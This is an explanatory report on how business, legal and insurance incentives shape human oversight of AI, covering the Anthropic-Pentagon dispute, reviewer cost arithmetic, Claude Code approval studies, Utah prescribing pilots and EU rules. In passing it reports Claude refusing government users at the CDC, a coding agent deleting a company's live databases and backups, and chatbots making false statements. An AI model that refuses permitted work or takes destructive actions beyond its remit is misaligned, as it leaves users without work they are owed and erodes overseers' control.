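In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, without giving it a fair chance to respond. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The government's lawyers had also stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. But Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and she did not say that it had to accept Anthropic's terms.

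Her ruling left the second designation in place, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic's good intentions did not protect it, because the law behind this designation covers a risk from "any person", whereas the law Lin considered refers to an "adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

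The two courts disagreed about how much power Anthropic had over its product. The Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its limits on military use. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that Claude had refused government users more than once. In one case it refused users at the Centers for Disease Control, which had the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can change its next model even if it can't alter one already installed.

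If a supplier requires human involvement only by contract, it has to trust the buyer to comply, much as one state has to trust another's promise of human control. Building the requirement into the model's training may work without that trust, but it gives the buyer more reason to fear that the model will fail in combat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major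 cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development. RedState's summary of the appeals court ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed, so the two sides may not agree on what Anthropic's limits were.

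### What other AI companies accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment and later published part of the contract. The terms of the other two agreements are known from press reports.

| Company | Permitted military uses | Terms on human control |
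|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Many, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Excludes fully autonomous weapons even where they are lawful |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose, reportedly | Autonomous weapons should have "appropriate" human oversight, but Google has no veto, reportedly |
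| xAI | All lawful uses, reportedly | None known |

OpenAI's clause sounds similar to Anthropic's but depends on what law and policy require. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon can't weaken the clause by rewriting its directive. But even the version in force then allows some weapons to choose their own targets. Google's reported wording has a similar weakness, since the customer decides what is appropriate.

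A technical condition may matter more. OpenAI said it would run its models only in data centres and would not install them on weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a data centre, so this would rule out one important kind of autonomous weapon. A drone with a working link could still follow the model's instructions. OpenAI also said it would keep control of its own safety measures. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was hardly neutral, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business.

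Google once went further than any of these contracts. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees protested against its work on Maven, then a project to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies, including Palantir, carried on the work, and Maven grew into the targeting system that American commanders used against Iran. In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its principles. Its executives explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI, which suggests that the company's restraint had depended partly on what others did.

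### Companies that sell autonomy

Some defence firms, including Anduril, sell autonomy itself. Another, Shield AI, sells software that flies aircraft without satellite navigation or a radio link. Such firms have as strong an interest in reliability as Anthropic does, because a firm whose drones attack their own side will lose customers. But they can make their products more reliable by improving the software, and any rule that requires an operator for each drone makes those products less useful.

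Leaders of companies that supply military AI disagree about whether weapons should make the final decision to kill. In 2024 Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, said nobody in the United States wanted such weapons. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has been more open to them, arguing that a weapon able to tell a school bus from a tank is morally better than a land mine that can't. His comparison is fair, but it leaves out the more relevant alternative, a smart weapon that also waits for a person to approve the strike.

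These firms can avoid the argument by letting the customer set the operator's role, as Anduril does with the Altius. They may also influence what the customer wants. Luckey and Musk are two of the three leaders of Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future military technology that Hegseth commissioned in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Watchdog groups have sued over its closed meetings and possible conflicts of interest. The study's conclusions aren't public, so outsiders don't know whether it will recommend removing people from any decision.

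### Chinese suppliers

Much less is known about the terms on which Chinese companies supply China's army. The drone maker DJI is the clearest case of a Chinese company that publicly opposes military use of its products. According to PetaPixel's *DJI Appeals US Court’s Decision to Uphold ‘Chinese Military Company’ Designation* (2025), DJI says it was the first in its industry to denounce the use of its drones in combat and has never made or marketed military equipment. The Pentagon nevertheless lists it as a Chinese military company, partly because its products have substantial military uses. DJI stopped selling in Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through other buyers and flew them in large numbers.

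Suppliers of AI models have even less control if they publish the models for anyone to download. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Norinco would not have needed DeepSeek's help or permission. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a model from the American company Meta, although the model's licence prohibited military use.

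No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly fought its government over a limit like Anthropic's. That may be because Chinese companies don't object, because they object privately, or because they expect to lose. A company in a one-party state is unlikely to win a ruling like Lin's. An American supplier that keeps a limit therefore has no reason to expect a Chinese supplier to do the same.

### The price of refusing

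Anthropic's military agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, a modest amount for a company of its size. The greater threat was to its other business. The company feared that the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. It had reason to estimate high because it was asking a court for protection, but more than a hundred business customers did contact it with worries about the label, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

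Refusing also brought some benefits. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation, it pointed to evidence that Anthropic had gained customers and a better reputation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google backed the company in court, so setting a limit probably helps a company recruit and keep scarce researchers, many of whom oppose work on autonomous weapons. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. Investors were presumably buying its civilian business, which had survived the dispute.

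Fear of lawsuits probably gives companies less reason to keep humans in military AI decisions than in civilian ones. American courts often protect contractors from claims over equipment built to the government's specifications. A mistaken strike could still damage a company's reputation, and an AI company that sells mainly to businesses and the public has more to lose from that than an arms maker.

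This one case can't show how suppliers in general would behave. Anthropic had large civilian revenues and had built its reputation on safety. A small firm with the Pentagon as its main customer might have agreed at once. The government's hostility also had several causes, and a different administration might have bought from someone else. Companies that quietly refuse a contract or give up a limit leave no court record. The dispute may also have changed what other companies do. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Their later acceptance of "any lawful use" is therefore poor evidence that they see no danger in it.

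### Replacing one supplier with another

One company's limit constrains the buyer only if the buyer can't get something similar elsewhere. Suppose the Pentagon has four capable suppliers and needs only one to agree. If each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be about 41%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 6%. In 2026, at least one supplier agreed before the end of the day.

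Replacing a supplier still takes time. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while threatening Anthropic, and the government allowed six months to remove Claude from military systems. A supplier whose product is better, or harder to replace, can delay a buyer or make it pay more. That might matter if Congress used the delay to write a rule, but it would matter little in a long arms race.

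Anthropic's limit also covered only a small part of the problem. Many autonomous weapons don't need a large language model, since a drone can recognise a tank with a much smaller program on a cheap chip. Human involvement could also be nominal under the limit, because Claude could help produce a list of targets as long as a person approved each strike, however briefly. Neither side seems to have publicly named a weapon that the limit kept out of service.

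If every supplier refused a military's terms, the military would have more difficulty, though it could still train its own models or use ones that anyone can download. Some companies might prefer that outcome, since none would lose business to a less careful rival. But companies can't secure it by signing a treaty, as states can, and competitors that agreed to refuse a customer's terms could face an antitrust case. A law requiring human control in certain weapons would apply to all of them, so a company that wanted the limit could obey it without losing the contract.

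## Business decisions on cost, liability and insurance

Far more companies use AI than supply it to armies. An insurer may use it to assess claims, a bank to screen loan applications and a clinic to renew prescriptions, and each has to decide whether an employee should check the results. These companies can often estimate the cost of both the check and the mistakes it prevents, so their interests are easier to work out than those of a government facing a possible war.

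### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose reviewing a case costs $5, the AI errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer catches half the errors, and each error costs $2,000. The reviewer then prevents one error in every hundred cases, which saves an average of $20 per case. The company has an unconditional reason to keep the reviewer, because the review saves more than it costs.

If the AI improves until it errs in only 0.2% of cases, review saves $2 but still costs $5, so the company drops it. The company also drops review if the AI still errs in 2% of cases but customers bear four-fifths of each loss, because review then saves the company only $4, although it saves the company and its customers $20 in total.

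| How often the AI errs | Cost of an error | Company's share | Review saves the company | Review saves everyone | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,000 | All | $20 | $20 | Keeps the reviewer |
| 0.2% | $2,000 | All | $2 | $2 | Drops the reviewer, and society gains |
| 2% | $2,000 | One fifth | $4 | $20 | Drops the reviewer, and society loses |
| 0.2% | $20,000 | All | $20 | $20 | Keeps the reviewer |

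With the other numbers unchanged, the company drops the reviewer once the AI errs in less than 0.5% of cases, or once the company bears less than a quarter of each loss. Dropping the reviewer is sensible if the AI has become reliable, since it isn't worth paying $5 to save $2. But if customers are bearing the losses, the company has no reason to bring the reviewer back unless courts or lawmakers give it one.

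Review can still be worth its cost as AI improves. Companies tend to give reliable software bigger decisions, and the last row of the table shows that a tenfold rise in the cost of an error cancels out a tenfold fall in the error rate. A company can also review only the doubtful cases. Suppose the AI errs in 0.2% of cases but can mark the 5% of cases that contain 80% of its errors. It errs in 3.2% of the marked cases, so checking one of them saves an average of $32, while checking any other case saves about 40 cents.

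The calculation slightly overstates the value of human review, because it leaves out the correct decisions that reviewers overturn and the customers who leave because they don't want to wait.

### How closely people check AI agents

The share of errors that the reviewer catches is the least certain number in the calculation. Some of the best evidence comes from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands or sending messages. By default, users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, used to have to approve or reject each action. They approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

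Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and an automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In the calculation above, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of errors would save $5.44 per case, barely more than the $5 cost. A person who reviewed commands after the automated check would save about 23 cents per case, because the testers refused only six of the commands that the check had missed.

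Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because its customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Still, in August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, while advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them fewer, larger questions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. As users gain experience, they also shift from approving actions beforehand to monitoring the agent and interrupting it when they see a need. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than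 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

In businesses that build their own agents on Claude, a person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the agents' actions. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude made these classifications for the study, and they don't show whether the person was paying attention. One software worker interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

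Researchers disagree about how to respond to the limits of human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, and that developers should design agents around what people can realistically monitor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every step of a long task, and would relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. A company that decided by cost would also relax them in much the same way, provided it could measure how often its agents made mistakes.

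### When courts make the company pay

Court rulings can raise the company's share of the loss. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada honour a discount for bereaved travellers that its chatbot had wrongly promised. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, describes a much larger claim. The solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $110 million from Google because Google's AI search summary falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River.

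American judges have also begun to consider who is responsible for an AI's decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. She didn't find that Workday had discriminated, but her ruling means that a software maker may be liable for rejections by employers that use its product.

Not every court has ruled this way. In a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026, a chatbot had promised a user compensation if its answer was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise didn't bind the company behind the chatbot.

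Even under a strict rule, a company may pay for only a small part of the harm. The Air Canada passenger won about C$800, and few people would go to a tribunal for that. If one wronged customer in five sues and recovers the whole loss, the company pays a fifth of the losses on average, as in the third row of the table, and is better off without a reviewer.

### What insurers will cover

A fully insured company has less reason to prevent errors, unless its insurer charges more for careless use of AI. If the insurer excludes losses caused by AI, the company bears them itself and has more reason to employ a human reviewer.

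In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The lawyer Alana McMullin said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that by July more insurers were applying to state regulators to use the forms. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so.

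Cyber insurers, by contrast, have tended to state that they cover losses involving AI. But a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Policies also tend to be written for break-ins by intruders. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's live databases and backups in nine seconds. If an agent does this with valid credentials, such a policy may not apply.

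Human involvement can affect whether an insurer pays. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI scribe that invents a crucial note about a patient. If a doctor reads the note and misses the error, the patient's claim is ordinary malpractice, which the doctor's policy should cover. If the note goes straight into a prescription order, cover is less certain. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for companies whose AI agents harm others, because professional liability policies generally require a wrongful act by the company itself.

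These policies give a company a reason to keep a person in the process, but not necessarily one who catches mistakes. A clinic may be better insured with a doctor who reviews AI output carelessly than with no doctor. Berkley's exclusion removes even that advantage because it applies to any use of AI, with no exception for output that a person approved.

Insurers could instead reward effective human review. Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, tests a client's models for weaknesses and compares the client's risk management with international standards before insuring it, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). A lower premium for companies that employ human reviewers would be the clearest sign that insurers think reviewers reduce risk, but insurers have said little publicly about offering one.

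Insurers have good reason to consider human review of AI decisions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. Insurers can't easily price a fault in a widely used model that causes losses at thousands of companies at once. Human reviewers at those companies wouldn't all miss the fault in the same way, so they would be worth more to an insurer than to any one employer.

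### Utah's shrinking medical review

Utah lets companies reduce human review as their AI proves reliable. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the relevant profession can agree to temporarily waive a state rule for a single company. In 2026, several companies began using these agreements to automate prescriptions.

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, and in the first phase a doctor must authorise every renewal. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, though a second doctor usually thought this unnecessary. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought it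 had been too cautious in about three out of ten of them.

Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physician review decreases in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must check each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions weekly. After that, a monthly check has to cover only a tenth of the prescriptions. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must show more than 98% agreement with doctors over 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000 before it moves to monthly samples.

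The savings are large enough to explain the interest. Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app and $50 a month for custom-mixed medicine, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300.

These trials are too small to rule out rare but serious errors. Even if doctors found no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If they found none among 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. High agreement is also weaker evidence of safety if the doctors have started to trust the software.

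Utah deals with this mainly by limiting the harm an error can do. Nolla can prescribe only a few creams and gels, whose likeliest side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. None of the prescribing pilots covers controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the state is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The state therefore lets companies drop the human reviewer where an error would do little harm, without waiting to learn exactly how rare errors are.

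Doctors objected to Doctronic's pilot. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the pilot only after its launch, asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, but it removed two drugs from the list and now requires 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of medicines instead of 250 overall. Nolla met the board before its own launch, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. Doctors have a financial interest in objecting, because such software replaces visits they are paid for, but they also know which renewals go wrong.

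### The Flash Crash and a common pause

A clinic can decide on its own how carefully to check prescriptions, but in financial markets, one company's stopping to check may be useless, or even harmful, unless other companies stop at the same time.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with American share prices already falling, a fund company started an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day at its lowest point, and it recovered most of the sudden drop within minutes. Some shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

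According to a joint report by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, many firms' systems stopped trading automatically, and people stepped in to assess the risk. But firms that paused also stopped buying, which left fewer buyers for everyone still selling. The futures price began to recover only after a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted all trading in the contract for five seconds, which stopped sellers as well as buyers.

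Trading firms had a common interest in a stable market, but as in a prisoner's dilemma, a firm that slowed down alone could lose business to those that didn't. American regulators solved this with a rule that applied to all of them. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in any of the largest companies' shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Price limits later replaced this rule. Separate rules halted the whole market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

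Trading pauses that apply to everyone can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what many funds were worth. A pause gives people time to think, but they may all decide to sell.

### European rules that require a person

Lawmakers can give companies a financial reason to use human review by making them pay for errors, or they can require review regardless of cost, so that it no longer depends on that reason. If the company in the example bears $400 of each $2,000 loss, review would break even if it had to bear another $100. The financial reason weakens as the AI improves, even if the law stays the same. A legal requirement doesn't depend on customers suing, but it could force the company to pay $5 for a review that saves $2.

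The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the case. Reviewing cases only on request costs a company much less than reviewing all of them. If one customer in a hundred asks for a $5 review, the average cost is five cents per case.

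Courts have made it harder for companies to rely on a clerk who approves everything, though the word "solely" seems to allow this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had made automated decisions to shut out drivers, because the employees involved had little more than a symbolic role. That December the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. These rulings make nominal human involvement a legal risk, at least when somebody sues and the court can learn what the clerk did.

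Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that companies use for hiring or credit. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The companies that use these systems must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except that two people must normally verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. It also sets no minimum time for a review.

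EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Companies had complained that the technical standards weren't ready. Their lobbying suggests that many expected to do less without the law, although some may have objected to the paperwork rather than the human review.

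### Commercial interests that rivals share

The AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe. American and Chinese makers of hiring software that want European customers would therefore have the same reason to build in human oversight, even if their governments had no agreement on it. Either could leave the feature out of the version it sells at home, so the Act can change products sold in Europe without changing practice elsewhere.

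Technical standards can spread further, because companies prefer to design a product once. American and Chinese experts both serve on the international committee that published a standard for managing AI in 2023. When an insurer such as Armilla checks a client against international standards, the client has a reason to follow them wherever it operates. But a standard for managing AI mostly concerns procedures, and a company can have excellent procedures for an AI system that nobody supervises closely.

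Some of China's civilian rules resemble Europe's. Under Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on their rights. China's 2022 rules for online medicine are stricter than any in Utah. They forbid AI from taking a doctor's place in diagnosis and treatment and ban prescriptions that AI generates automatically, so Nolla's acne service would be illegal there.

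Some Chinese rules protect the state more than the customer. Regulations on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require companies to let people intervene manually, partly so that news pages and lists of popular searches promote the values the Communist Party favours. Such a rule keeps people involved, but for a different purpose than a rule against mistaken loan refusals, and an American company would gain nothing by matching it.

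Financial stability is a more genuine common interest, since a crash in New York or Shanghai can hurt investors in both the US and China. Both governments wanted to stop panics, and neither needed a treaty, because a trading halt that works helps the country that imposes it whatever the other does. But they could share that aim without knowing which rule would work. China introduced its own market-wide halt on 4 January 2016. It closed the market early twice in the first four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the next halt, and regulators suspended it.

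### Whether competition removes people step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that commercial interests will eventually lead companies to remove people from decisions. As AI becomes better and faster at decisions about investment, supplies and hiring, companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that don't, and may have to give it up or go out of business. Companies will also stop training people for work they expect to automate, which will leave fewer people able to check the AI's work later.

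Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work, spending and taxes. If AI replaces that work, people lose influence as workers and consumers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to weaken the rules that keep people involved. The result could be a permanent loss of human control over society, even if nobody plans it and the AI doesn't rebel.

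The reviewer calculation supports part of this argument. A company that pays $5 for a review worth $2 will lose out to competitors, but so will one that drops a review worth $20, as long as it bears the resulting losses itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly object that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their objection weakens as AI improves, and it doesn't apply to losses that fall on other people.

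This calculation also leaves out the loss that most worries Kulveit and colleagues. A bank could automate every loan decision, make fewer mistakes than before and treat each customer fairly. But if every bank did so, people would no longer decide where credit goes. No single loan causes this loss, so better liability rules wouldn't prevent it. Requiring a person in each decision might not prevent it either, if that person always agreed with the machine.

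Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario treats technology as the main cause of social change and people as bystanders. The scenario's feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies also resist through political conflict, organised opposition and changes of mind. Expecting to lose control can itself change events, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can start a run on it.

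The Utah medical board's protest and insurers' exclusions of AI are small examples of such resistance. But Doctronic's pilot continued after the protest, and the state still plans to reduce review in stages. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline will be smooth or inevitable, but they don't show that resistance will come early enough or keep people in the decisions that matter. Most of the evidence so far concerns software and low-risk medicine, where giving up a human check may be the right choice.

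### The reviewer who takes the blame

Companies may also keep a human reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise her correctly, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised both the driver and Uber's weak safety procedures. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given one person the job of watching the road for hours in case the software failed, a task that people are known to do badly.

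A company can save money by employing a human reviewer who prevents no errors. Suppose a reviewer catches nothing, but their signature lets the company pass a quarter of each $2,000 loss to the reviewer or the reviewer's insurer. If errors occur in 2% of cases, the signature saves the company an average of $10 per case and costs $5. The company would keep the reviewer even though its customers would be no safer.

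Employers find it hard to pass losses to ordinary employees because they usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes. It is easier with outside contractors and licensed professionals who carry their own insurance. In Utah, every prescription the AI issues carries a doctor's name. Once Nolla reaches its last stage, up to nine in ten of those prescriptions may go out without any doctor reading them, before or afterwards.

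To keep companies from avoiding responsibility, Utah requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside money to pay claims themselves, and it bars them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, finds Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's responsibility for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). A company that pays for its errors has a reason to give the physician enough time to find them, but if the physician pays instead, the company saves money by hurrying the review.
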